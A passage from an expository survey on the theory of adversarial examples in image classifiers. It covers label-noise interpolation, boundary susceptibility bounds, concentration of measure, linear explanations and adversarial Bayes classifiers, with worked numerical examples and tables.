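Their experiments partly support this. In one, they took a single image of a 0 and a single image of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was strong, the network could tell the examples apart well enough to memorise the wrong labels. Over a range of flip rates, its test error stayed near zero while its robust error jumped. When the pixel noise was weak, the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. In the network's internal representation, most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class.

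Adversarial training seems to avoid some of this memorisation. In one experiment, 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, or about 9,000, were given random labels. An ordinary network fitted all of the random labels. An adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels, so it still fitted roughly 8,000 of the random labels. Adversarially trained networks also tend to fail to fit rare but correctly labelled images, which lowers accuracy on similar test images.

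Wrong labels cannot be the whole cause of adversarial examples, and Sanyal and colleagues do not claim that they are. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) worked out how much the theory can explain. They removed the assumption that each ball has a single true label and proved that, for inputs in any bounded region, every classifier that interpolates enough noisy data has a robust error of at least 25%. The amount of data needed depends on how many balls of radius r/2 it takes to cover the region. For the full space of MNIST images at r = 0.2 in the maximum norm, the theorem needs about 10^784 examples, whereas real networks show the effect with 50,000.

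Using measurements on CIFAR-10, Paleka and Sanyal found that real images would have to fill a part of that space with dimension below 2 for the number of balls to be small enough, which is not realistic. A better proof cannot close the gap either without further assumptions. For points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, they showed that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels and still have a robust error close to zero when d is large. With as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has, that is about 19 trillion examples. The example is artificial, since nearly all of the sphere belongs to one class, but it shows that wrong labels do not by themselves force a classifier to be fragile in high dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that classifiers become fragile because training tends to fit the wrong labels in fragile ways. They also found that human labellers' mistakes do less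 damage than the same number of random ones.

### Interpolation under small attacks

Peng and Yang (2026) calculated the price of interpolation in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*. Regression means predicting a number instead of a class, so their results bear on decision boundaries only by analogy. The true function has smoothness β, the training values contain random noise, and the error is the squared gap between the true value at an input and the prediction at the worst input within r of it. Without an attack, the best interpolating method learns at the same rate as the best method of any kind. With a small attack, its worst-case error is of order

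r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)) + nr^d.

The first two terms apply to every method. The third applies only to interpolating methods and is proportional to the expected number of training points within an attacker's reach. An interpolating method fits the noise in each of those points. With d = 2 and β = 1, the attack increases the error of other methods by about r² and that of interpolating methods by about nr², which is n times as much.

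The third term grows with n, so more data can make an interpolating method less robust. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". Once nr^d reaches a constant, the error no longer shrinks at all, and no change of network architecture can avoid this as long as the network fits its noisy data almost exactly. Their simulations with 80 training points and one input variable show how abruptly the damage appears:

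| Method | Fit to the training values | Error, no attack | Error, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | smoothed | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each value | close | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a spike at each value | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Network with the smallest weights that fit | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

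Without an attack, the first and third methods perform almost equally well, and a test set would hardly distinguish them. Under an attack with r = 0.05, the method that interpolates has five times the error of the other.

It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs. With hundreds of dimensions and r well below 1, nr^d is practically zero for any real dataset, so the guaranteed damage disappears, much as in Paleka and Sanyal's calculation. Peng and Yang acknowledge that a higher dimension can soften the effect. The theory of benign overfitting has the opposite limitation. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) notes that almost all such results for neural networks need d to be much larger than n, which is often unrealistic.

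Overfitting can be harmless even under attack if the labels are correct. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified vision transformer, a network that weighs the patches of an image against one another. In the images studied, one patch carries a signal that determines the label, and the others contain only random noise. If the signal is strong enough and r is somewhat smaller than the signal, adversarial training brings the training error close to zero and keeps the robust error on new images small. This does not conflict with Sanyal and colleagues' theorem, because all the labels are correct and the network overfits only noise in the images.

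Clean labels alone do not make a model robust, however. Ranade and Sahai study a linear regression problem in which every label is exactly right and depends on only one direction in the input space. Gradient methods that start from zero build their predictor from the training examples, so the predictor also picks up a residue of the examples' irrelevant features. A random new input overlaps only slightly with this residue, so the test error can be low after a few examples. But an attacker can shift an input directly along the residue, and making the residue small enough for the predictor to withstand this takes considerably more examples.

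## How can a small gap between the boundaries expose many inputs?

A classifier can be wrong on very few inputs and still have a misclassified point close to nearly every input. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, all with the true label 1, and a learned rule predicts 1 everywhere except on 50 strips. Each strip is 0.0001 wide, and their centres are at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on. Together they cover 0.5% of the interval, so the ordinary error is 0.5%. But every input is within 0.01 of a strip, so an attacker who can move each input by up to r = 0.01 can make the rule wrong on all of them.

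If the same errors formed a single strip 0.005 wide in the middle of the interval, the attacker could reach it from only 2.5% of inputs. Each separate strip exposes its own width plus r on either side, so when strips are thin, the share of inputs exposed depends almost entirely on the number of strips. Making the 50 strips ten times thinner would cut the ordinary error to 0.05% but still leave every input exposed. In the extreme case, the strips shrink to isolated points, like the mislabelled training examples that an interpolating classifier fits.

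### Splitting the damage in two

The boundary susceptibility of a classifier f is the probability that a random input lies within the attack radius of a change in the predicted label:

Bᵣ(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ f(X) for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r ).

In the strip example every input, inside a strip or outside, can reach the other label, so Bᵣ(f) = 1.

Zhang, Peng and Yang use this quantity to split up the adversarial excess risk, which is the robust error of f minus the Bayes risk. They prove that for every classifier and every distribution,

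½ ( R(f) − R(f⋆) + Bᵣ(f) ) ≤ Rᵣ(f) − R(f⋆) ≤ R(f) − R(f⋆) + Bᵣ(f).

The adversarial excess risk therefore lies between half of, and the whole of, the ordinary excess risk plus the boundary susceptibility.

The proof proceeds one input x at a time. Let w = |2η(x) − 1|, so the Bayes classifier errs at x with probability (1 − w)/2. Let e be the ordinary excess error of f at x, which is w if f disagrees with the Bayes classifier there and 0 if it agrees.

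If f gives the same label to everything within r of x, the attacker gains nothing. The adversarial excess at x is then e, which lies between e/2 and e. If f gives both labels within r of x, the attacker can find the wrong one whatever the true label is. The robust error at x is then 1, and the excess is 1 − (1 − w)/2 = (1 + w)/2. This is at most 1, and so at most e + 1. It is also at least (e + 1)/2, because e is at most w. Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem.

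The adversarial excess risk is close to the upper bound when the labels near the boundary are certain, as in the strip example, and closer to the lower bound when both labels are almost equally likely there. In the two-normal example, with a learned threshold of 0.3 and r = 0.3, the ordinary excess risk is 1.1%, and 14.5% of inputs are susceptible (those between 0 and 0.6). By the theorem, the adversarial excess risk is between 7.8% and 15.6%, and the actual value is 9.3%.

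In 2019, Zhang, Xing and colleagues had given an exact formula:

Rᵣ(f) = R(f) + P( f(X) = Y and f(x′) ≠ f(X) for some x′ with ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r ).

Its last term counts only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. They built a training method, TRADES, on this formula. One part of its objective rewards correct predictions, and the other penalises predictions that change within the attack radius, which pushes the boundary away from the data. The 2026 version is accurate only to within a factor of two, but its boundary term does not involve the labels, so one could estimate that term for a given classifier from unlabelled inputs.

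### What more data can remove

The decomposition reduces a question about attacks to how far the learned boundary is from the ideal one and how many inputs lie near the learned boundary. Zhang, Peng and Yang work out how small a learner can make the total with n examples on the hardest distribution that meets certain conditions.

The inputs must fill a unit cube in d dimensions without very dense or empty areas. The function η must have smoothness β. When β is at most 1, this means that moving an input by a distance t changes η by at most a constant times t^β. Finally, the share of inputs where η is within t of 1/2 must be at most of order t^α, so a larger α means fewer uncertain inputs. (These symbols have nothing to do with the α and β of the 2016 theorems.) If αβ < 1 and η is equally smooth in every direction, the best achievable adversarial excess risk is of order

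n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the usual error from learning from a finite sample, and it shrinks as n grows. The second term does not contain n, and it remains even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly, because for some distributions no classifier can avoid it. When αβ > 1, the second term is of order r.

With d = 1, β = 1 and α = 1/2, the two terms are n^(−1/2) and r^(3/4). Ignoring constants, with 10,000 examples and an attack radius of 0.01, the first term is 0.010 and the second is 0.032. Increasing the number of examples to a million reduces the first term to 0.001 but doesn't change the second.

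The two terms are equal at the transition radius, which is of order n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)), or n^(−2/3) in this example. That is about 0.002 for 10,000 examples and 0.0001 for a million. The term for limited data is larger below this radius, and the term for the attack is larger above it, where collecting more examples barely helps.

The second term comes from small islands in the ideal rule. Suppose η dips below 1/2 over a stretch of width h and then rises again, so the Bayes classifier predicts 0 on that stretch and 1 on either side. A learner that keeps this island makes the inputs near its edges susceptible, which adds risk of order r. Erasing the island leads to ordinary errors there instead, and because η differs from 1/2 by about h^β on the island, these add about h × h^β = h^(β+1) to the risk.

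Erasing therefore adds less loss than keeping for islands narrower than r^(1/(β+1)). With β = 1 and r = 0.01, the learner should erase islands up to about 0.1 wide, ten times the attack radius. The condition on uncertain inputs limits the number of islands of width h to order h^(αβ−1). Multiplying this number by r gives the second term of the rate when h is the width at which keeping and erasing add equal loss.

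The first term shrinks much more slowly in higher dimensions. With β = 1 and α = 1/2, halving it takes four times as many examples in one dimension and 256 times as many in ten. If η is smoother in some directions than in others, the first term depends on an average of the smoothness over all directions, but the second depends only on the roughest direction. Extra smoothness in the other directions therefore makes learning easier without reducing the order of the second term.

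### The price of ordinary accuracy

Erasing islands raises the ordinary error, so a learner that insists on the best ordinary accuracy has to keep islands that it would be safer to erase. Zhang, Peng and Yang quantify this by allowing the learner an ordinary excess risk of at most ε and asking how well it can then do under attack. For β = 1 and α = 1/2, the attack adds the following to the statistical term, again ignoring constants:

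| Allowed ordinary excess ε | Cost of the attack | Example with r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| up to r^(3/2) | r^(1/2) | 0.100 at ε = 0.001 |
| between r^(3/2) and r^(3/4) | r · ε^(−1/3) | 0.050 at ε = 0.008 |
| above r^(3/4) | r^(3/4) | 0.032 at ε = 0.032 |

In the middle row, a larger allowance lets the learner erase wider islands, so fewer susceptible inputs remain. Past r^(3/4), further erasing would do more harm than good.

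The paper's example takes r = n^(−1/2) and an allowance of order n^(−1/2), the best possible rate for ordinary error. The adversarial excess risk can shrink like n^(−3/8) without the limit on ordinary error, but only like n^(−1/3) with it. The ratio of these rates is n^(1/24), which is less than 2 for a million examples, so the conflict is mild. At the larger radius of 0.01, the ratio for a million examples is about 3.

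This complicates the 2016 advice to use a richer class. A richer class can follow the ideal boundary more closely, including its small islands, but the extra detail may reduce accuracy under attack more than it improves ordinary accuracy. In a simulation with 400 examples, Zhang, Peng and Yang chose how strongly to smooth a classifier in two ways, by its ordinary error and by its robust error on held-out data. Choosing by ordinary error led to much higher boundary susceptibility as r grew, while choosing by robust error raised the ordinary excess risk only modestly.

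### Many tiny changes add up

The exponent of the attack term in the rate doesn't contain the dimension d, although the omitted constants may depend on d. Dimension matters much more in other work. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the way a linear model adds up its inputs.

A linear classifier computes a score, w·x + b, and predicts a label from its sign. An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to r can lower the score most by shifting each one by r against the sign of its weight. If there are d coordinates and the weights have average absolute value m, this lowers the score by r·m·d. For a given r and m, the change in score therefore grows with the number of coordinates, even though no single coordinate changes by more than r.

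Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so they move the score by only about r·m·√d when the weights are of similar size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has d = 3,072 numbers, the deliberate change moves the score about 55 times as far as the random one. An engineer who tested the classifier with random noise could easily miss the weakness.

High dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable, however. If two classes differ by a fixed amount in every coordinate, and the weights follow that difference, the gap between their scores also grows in proportion to d, so the attacker gains nothing from the extra coordinates. The attacker benefits when the classifier combines many weak clues, as in an example by Tsipras and colleagues that *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2019) uses to introduce the subject.

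An input might consist of 3,072 measurements, each with a mean of +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, plus independent random noise of standard deviation 1. A single measurement is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but the sign of the average gives the right class 99.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.1 toward the other class, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the means are reversed and the accuracy falls to 0.3%.

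Goodfellow and his co-authors found the same effect in a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

The fast gradient sign method approximates a neural network by a linear function around each image and shifts every pixel by r in the direction that most increases the training loss. The attack requires little computation, yet it made one network misclassify 89.4% of digits at r = 0.25. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" treats this success as evidence that networks behave much like linear models over short distances. Training on randomly perturbed digits hardly helped, as the error under attack was still at least 86.2%.

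Their explanation is compatible with the argument that complexity helps. A linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training example and still give different examples different labels. A network with enough units can represent a function that does both, although ordinary training does not favour it.

### Why most inputs lie near any error set

The linear explanation depends on the form of the classifier, but another argument applies to any classifier and relies only on how the inputs are distributed. Many high-dimensional distributions have a property called concentration of measure, which means that most points lie close to every set of moderate probability. If the classifier's errors form such a set, most inputs lie close to an error.

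The normal distribution gives the clearest numbers. Let an input consist of d = 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, and let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, with probability 0.1%. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, the probability that a random input lies within a Euclidean distance r of E is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + r ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Since Φ⁻¹(0.001) = −3.09, this reaches one half at r = 3.09. A typical input has length √3,072, or about 55.4, so half of all inputs can reach an error by moving about 6% of that length. Spread evenly over the coordinates, the change is 0.056 standard deviations in each.

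The inequality is an equality when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as every input whose first coordinate exceeds 3.09. A typical input has a first coordinate near 0, so it has to move about 3.09 to reach E. The input is long because of its other 3,071 coordinates, which don't affect this distance. If E has any other shape with the same probability, at least as many inputs lie within a given distance of it, just as fifty strips expose more of the interval than one.

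In three dimensions, the same distance of 3.09 would be a large change, almost twice the length of a typical input. Better accuracy helps only slowly, since cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million increases the distance from 3.1 to 4.8.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of geometry on an artificial task. The inputs lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet an attack that moved points only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

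"Adversarial Spheres" proves that, for any classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√d. This distance is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap that holds 1% of the area starts 0.98 above the equator. In 500 dimensions it starts only about 0.10 above the equator, near most of the sphere's area. Three kinds of network, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to the greatest average distance possible for their error rates. In this task, a more complex network was no safer than a simple one with the same error rate.

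One of the three networks shows how such rare errors arise. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one for each direction, and it makes no errors if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A random point has a small component in every direction, so the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards directions where these effects don't cancel. When the same network was trained on 50 million fresh points, every coefficient was in the range and there were no adversarial examples, so here more data solved the problem without a richer model class.

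Dohmatob extended the result to many other distributions, including normal distributions with unequal variances and distributions produced by transformations that stretch distances by a limited factor. If a class has noise level σ and the classifier mislabels a share q of it, the critical radius is σ√(2 log(1/q)). Robust accuracy falls rapidly beyond this radius and is no higher than q at twice the radius. If the attacker may change all d coordinates, the critical change per coordinate is the critical radius divided by √d. For σ = 1, q = 1% and d = 3,072, this is 0.055.

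All these bounds assume a classifier that makes some ordinary errors. Dohmatob (2020) points out in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that a different kind of argument is needed to show that even an error-free classifier is vulnerable.

### When the data do not spread out

The pixel values in a photograph are not independent random numbers, so the calculation for a normal distribution may not apply to photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided this problem by adding normal noise to a photograph, so that the noisy copies are normally distributed around it. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more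 than 20 times as far.

Real networks came close to this prediction for most test images. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a picture "miniature poodle". The linear formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, an attack found an error only 0.024 away. These results suggest that networks' error rates in noise can account for adversarial examples without a strangely shaped boundary, but they do not explain why networks make errors in noise.

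For natural images without added noise, the concentration argument is much weaker. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of MNIST's digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Given the geometry of the data, these errors could have been about five times as far away.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate concentration from samples of real data, and *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) made the estimates much tighter. Prescott and colleagues found a set that contains about 5% of CIFAR-10 images. An attacker with a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm, who can change each pixel by at most that amount, can reach this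 set from only 6.3% of images. Images vary far more in some directions than in others, and a set at the far end of a direction with high variation is hard to reach. For instance, the brightest 5% of images would be out of reach from most others at this radius.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on these datasets. Their result shows that errors could be arranged so that few inputs lie near them, but it does not show that any learning method would arrange them that way. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a realistic limit on robustness must also account for the labels, because the inputs' positions alone do not determine where a classifier is likely to err.

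Dohmatob had interpreted one MNIST experiment as support for his theorem. As the maximum perturbation r grew, a network's robust accuracy fell slowly and then sharply, as the theorem predicts for concentrated data. But Prescott and colleagues found a set of about 1.3% of MNIST images that an attacker with r = 0.3 could reach from only 1.8% of images, so concentration probably doesn't explain the sharp fall.

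A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues makes adversarial examples unavoidable if no class of images is too densely packed. Higher resolution does not bring images closer to meeting this condition. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) estimated the volume that each class occupies. For photographs of vegetable seeds, it was about e^(−0.8d) at 32 × 32 pixels and e^(−2.9d) at 96 × 96. With classes this dense, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Small volumes alone do not make a robust classifier possible, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

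Even so, attacks became easier as resolution increased. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same images at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For an adversarially trained network on the seed photographs, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of images fell from 0.00024 to 0.00004, a factor of 5.6. In the normal model, the total distance to an error stays fixed as d grows, so 39 times as many pixels would have reduced the mean squared change by a factor of 39. The effect of dimension is real but weaker than in that model. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

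Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's explanation in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) better fits tightly packed data. They assume that natural inputs lie on surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. A boundary can then be correct everywhere on the surfaces but wrong just off them. Each dimension the surfaces lack gives an attacker another direction in which to move an input.

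The earlier classifier that added a redundant measurement x₂ to x₁ had this weakness, and the change needed to exploit it can be tiny. Suppose that x₂ is zero in every natural input and the classifier instead uses the sign of x₁ + 100x₂. It still makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can flip its prediction for an input with x₁ = 1 by lowering x₂ to −0.02. All its adversarial excess risk comes from boundary susceptibility.

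## Is the ideal boundary itself safe from attack?

In the 2016 argument, the danger comes from the gap between the learned and ideal boundaries. Closing that gap would make a classifier safe only if the ideal boundary is itself hard to attack. The Bayes classifier has the lowest ordinary error, but it is defined without reference to attacks.

### A boundary that depends on the attack radius

Frank works out a simple case with one measurement x between −1 and 1. Weighted by how common each class is, the density of class 1 is (1 − x)/3 and that of class 0 is (1 + x)/6. The two are equal at x = 1/3, so the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 below 1/3 and class 0 above. It misclassifies 22.2% of inputs.

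An attacker can make a threshold t misclassify every class 0 input below t + r and every class 1 input above t − r. Raising t slightly exposes more class 0 inputs near t + r and protects class 1 inputs near t − r. The robust error is lowest where these effects cancel, which is where the density of class 0 at t + r equals the density of class 1 at t − r. Here that gives t = (1 + r)/3, so the best threshold rises from 0.33 at r = 0 to 0.40 at r = 0.2.

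At that radius, the move lowers the robust error only from 32.1% to 32.0%. Above a radius of about 0.22, however, the most robust rule predicts class 1 for every input. This rule is wrong on a third of inputs, but no attack can change its predictions, so its robust error is also a third. At r = 0.4, the Bayes classifier's robust error is 44%.

The boundaries can differ much more than this. Suppose two equally common classes follow normal distributions with mean 0, and the standard deviation is 1 in class 1 and 2 in class 0. Frank's formula for this kind of problem gives the following boundaries at r = 0.5:

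| Rule | Predicts class 1 between | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | −1.36 and 1.36 | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| Most robust rule | −2.35 and 2.35 | 38.9% | 45.5% |

Under this attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than a rule that gives every input the same label, which errs half the time.

In the earlier example of two normal distributions with means of +1 and −1 and equal variances, the ideal threshold of 0 is also the most robust one at every attack radius up to 1, which is half the gap between the means. Dohmatob gives such a pair of distributions as a case where the Bayes classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible robust error, but according to Frank's calculation, this happens only when the radius is larger than half the gap between the means.

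### Is there always a most robust rule, and only one?

*On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) shows that, under general conditions, there is an adversarial Bayes classifier, a rule with the lowest possible robust error at radius r. This needs proof because, in principle, a sequence of ever better rules could approach a robust error that no rule attains. Anyone who knows η can find the ordinary Bayes classifier one input at a time, but whether a prediction at x is safe from attack depends on the predictions everywhere within r of x. The extended version corrects two errors in the theorem statements of the conference paper and covers attacks in any norm.

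They also prove that some adversarial Bayes classifier places every point in a ball with a single label and radius r, the attack radius. In one dimension, this rules out intervals shorter than 2r. An attacker can move any input out of such an interval, so the interval protects no inputs and exposes those on either side to attack. The Bayes classifier may need these short intervals for its accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues calculated how much removing them reduces accuracy.

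Several rules can tie for the lowest robust error. Frank counts two of them as the same if relabelling any part of the region where they disagree leaves the robust error unchanged, but even by that standard there can be more than one best rule. Suppose inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the probability of label 1 is 1/4 for inputs up to 0 and 3/4 above 0. At r = 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 has a robust error of 40%. The threshold at 0 has an ordinary error of 25%, but those at −0.2 and 0.2 have 30%. A learner that picks either of those two loses five points of ordinary accuracy and gains no robustness, so choosing carefully among the most robust rules can reduce the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness.

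Uniqueness also matters for training, according to a follow-up result that Frank reports for distributions with a density. Even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model class, adversarial training with a convex loss, the usual kind, is guaranteed to approach the lowest robust error only if the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in this sense.

Frank proves that, in one dimension, at least one most robust boundary lies within r of the ideal one when inputs are uniform on an interval, or when the input always determines the label, given some continuity conditions. The example with equal means meets neither condition, and its boundary moved by 0.99 at r = 0.5. For any number of dimensions d, *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) proves that the most robust boundary approaches the ideal one as r shrinks, if the difference between the weighted densities changes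 at a nonzero rate across the ideal boundary. The proven distance is at most of order r^(1/(d+2)). This guarantees almost nothing for CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, where r^(1/(d+2)) is still 0.998 at r = 0.001. The paper conjectures that the distance is actually of order r.

### Errors that no classifier can avoid

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calculates the lowest error any classifier can achieve under attack, without looking for the classifier that achieves it. An attacker who can move each input by up to r can move two inputs from different classes to the same point if they are at most 2r apart. A classifier gives that point one label, so it gets at most one of the two right.

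For example, suppose only eight inputs occur, all equally often. Class 0 consists of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0, and class 1 of 3.5, 4.6, 6.0 and 7.0. At r = 0.5, an attacker can move either 3.0 or 3.5 to 3.25, and either 4.0 or 4.6 to 4.3. Every classifier therefore makes at least one error per pair under attack, which gives a robust error of at least 25%. If we paired 3.5 with 4.0 instead, we could not pair 3.0 or 4.6 with anything and could guarantee only one error, so the best bound comes from making as many pairs as possible.

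A threshold at 4.05 reaches the bound, because it misclassifies only 3.5 and 4.0 under attack. It gets 3.5 wrong even without an attack. A rule that labels all eight inputs correctly has no ordinary error, but an attacker can move each of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0 onto a neighbour from the other class, so its robust error is at least 37.5%.

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that this works for general distributions. With two equally common classes, the lowest robust error is exactly half of the largest share of each class that can be paired with inputs from the other class at most 2r away. In the example, that share is two inputs out of four. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, in which one class's distribution is moved onto the other's so that as little of it as possible moves farther than 2r. The theorem also covers attacks that can't be described by a distance. Dohmatob, who generalised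 it further, gives the example of erasing a few pixels. Unlike the bounds from concentration of measure, these bounds apply even to classifiers that make no ordinary errors.

### Weak clues that an attacker can reverse

For two normal distributions that differ only in their means, Bhagoji and colleagues show that a flat boundary is the most robust at every attack radius r, though its direction may depend on r. Suppose the coordinates are independent, each with variance 1, and the attack uses the maximum norm. The attacker can make the two classes identical in any coordinate whose means are at most r from their midpoint, so the most robust rule ignores those coordinates, although the Bayes classifier uses them.

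Tsipras and colleagues (2019) built an extreme example of this difference by combining one strong clue with many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time, and the weak clues are the 3,072 noisy measurements from the previous section, with means of +0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other. The ideal rule combines all the clues and is right on 99.9% of inputs, but on only 1.2% if an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.1. A rule that uses only the sign of the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

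No rule can be highly accurate on both natural and attacked inputs. The attack gives a class 1 input the weak measurements of class 0, while its strong clue usually still indicates class 1. The result looks exactly like a natural class 0 input whose strong clue is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of class 0, so a rule with 99.9% accuracy must label nearly all of them class 0, and therefore mislabels the attacked inputs too. Its accuracy under attack is at most 0.1% × 95/5, or 1.9%.

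Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that this example resembles image classification. The example's classes overlap, and its conclusion requires an attack radius of at least twice the weak clues' means. They argue that in real image datasets the classes are much farther apart than an attacker can move an image.

### How far apart are real images?

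Yang and colleagues used the maximum norm to measure the distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
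| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

With a few exceptions, images from different classes were more than twice the attack radius apart, so no attack could turn two of them into the same image. The exceptions were a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, such as three of SVHN's 73,257 training images.

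If whole classes are this far apart, a rule that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust. An attacker who moves an image by r leaves it at most r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such rules.

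These distances are between sampled images, however, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying distributions may be closer together. In high dimensions, samples can be far apart even if their labels are random. Suppose 50,000 images of CIFAR-10's size are filled with random pixel values and each is labeled by a coin toss. Every two images will almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one pixel value. This sample is better separated than any in the table, but no classifier can predict the label of a new image. Real photographs are different, since networks predict their labels well without an attack. Still, the measured distances alone do not prove that any rule would be robust on new images.

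The same caution applies to transport bounds computed from samples. Bhagoji and colleagues paired 2,000 training images of class 3 with 2,000 of class 7 from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. In the maximum norm, the lower bound on robust error was almost always zero until r = 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. In the Euclidean norm, the bound rose above zero at large radii, but adversarially trained networks had higher error than the bound. This gap grew with r and was largest for CIFAR-10. On that dataset, adversarial training failed to converge above r = 1.5, although an attacker would need a much larger radius to reduce every classifier to guessing.

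### A lower estimate of what is possible

Zhang and Sun (2024) are more pessimistic in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a computer can prove that no allowed change makes the classifier wrong. They argue that demanding robustness spreads each example's label over all the points within r, which blurs the classes into one another, and they prove that this blurring cannot lower the Bayes risk. They then add to this risk the share of inputs that lie too close to the blurred boundary for any rule to be robust there.

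On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents with a known distribution, the resulting limit is 85.72% at r = 0.15, and their trained network reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at r = 2/255, they estimate a limit of 67.49%, while the best certified result by 2023 was 62.84%. They respond to the argument from separated classes by pointing out that taking or compressing a photograph loses information. When people relabelled CIFAR-10, they disagreed on the labels of more than a third of the images.

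The CIFAR-10 limit is better read as an estimate than as a bound. It is hard to reconcile with a network Frank cites, which has 71% robust accuracy at r = 8/255, four times the radius used for the limit. That accuracy was measured with attacks rather than proved, so the true value may be lower. But Zhang and Sun's reasoning covers every classifier, certified or not, and a prediction that withstands all changes up to the larger radius also withstands those within the smaller one. Their limit depends on a density estimate that places a small bump of probability on each training image, and such estimates are unreliable in thousands of dimensions. The formula can also overshoot when the distribution is known exactly. In the two-normal example at r = 0.3, it gives a minimum robust error of 24.5%, but the threshold 0 achieves 24.2%.

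### Networks trained where the ideal boundary is known

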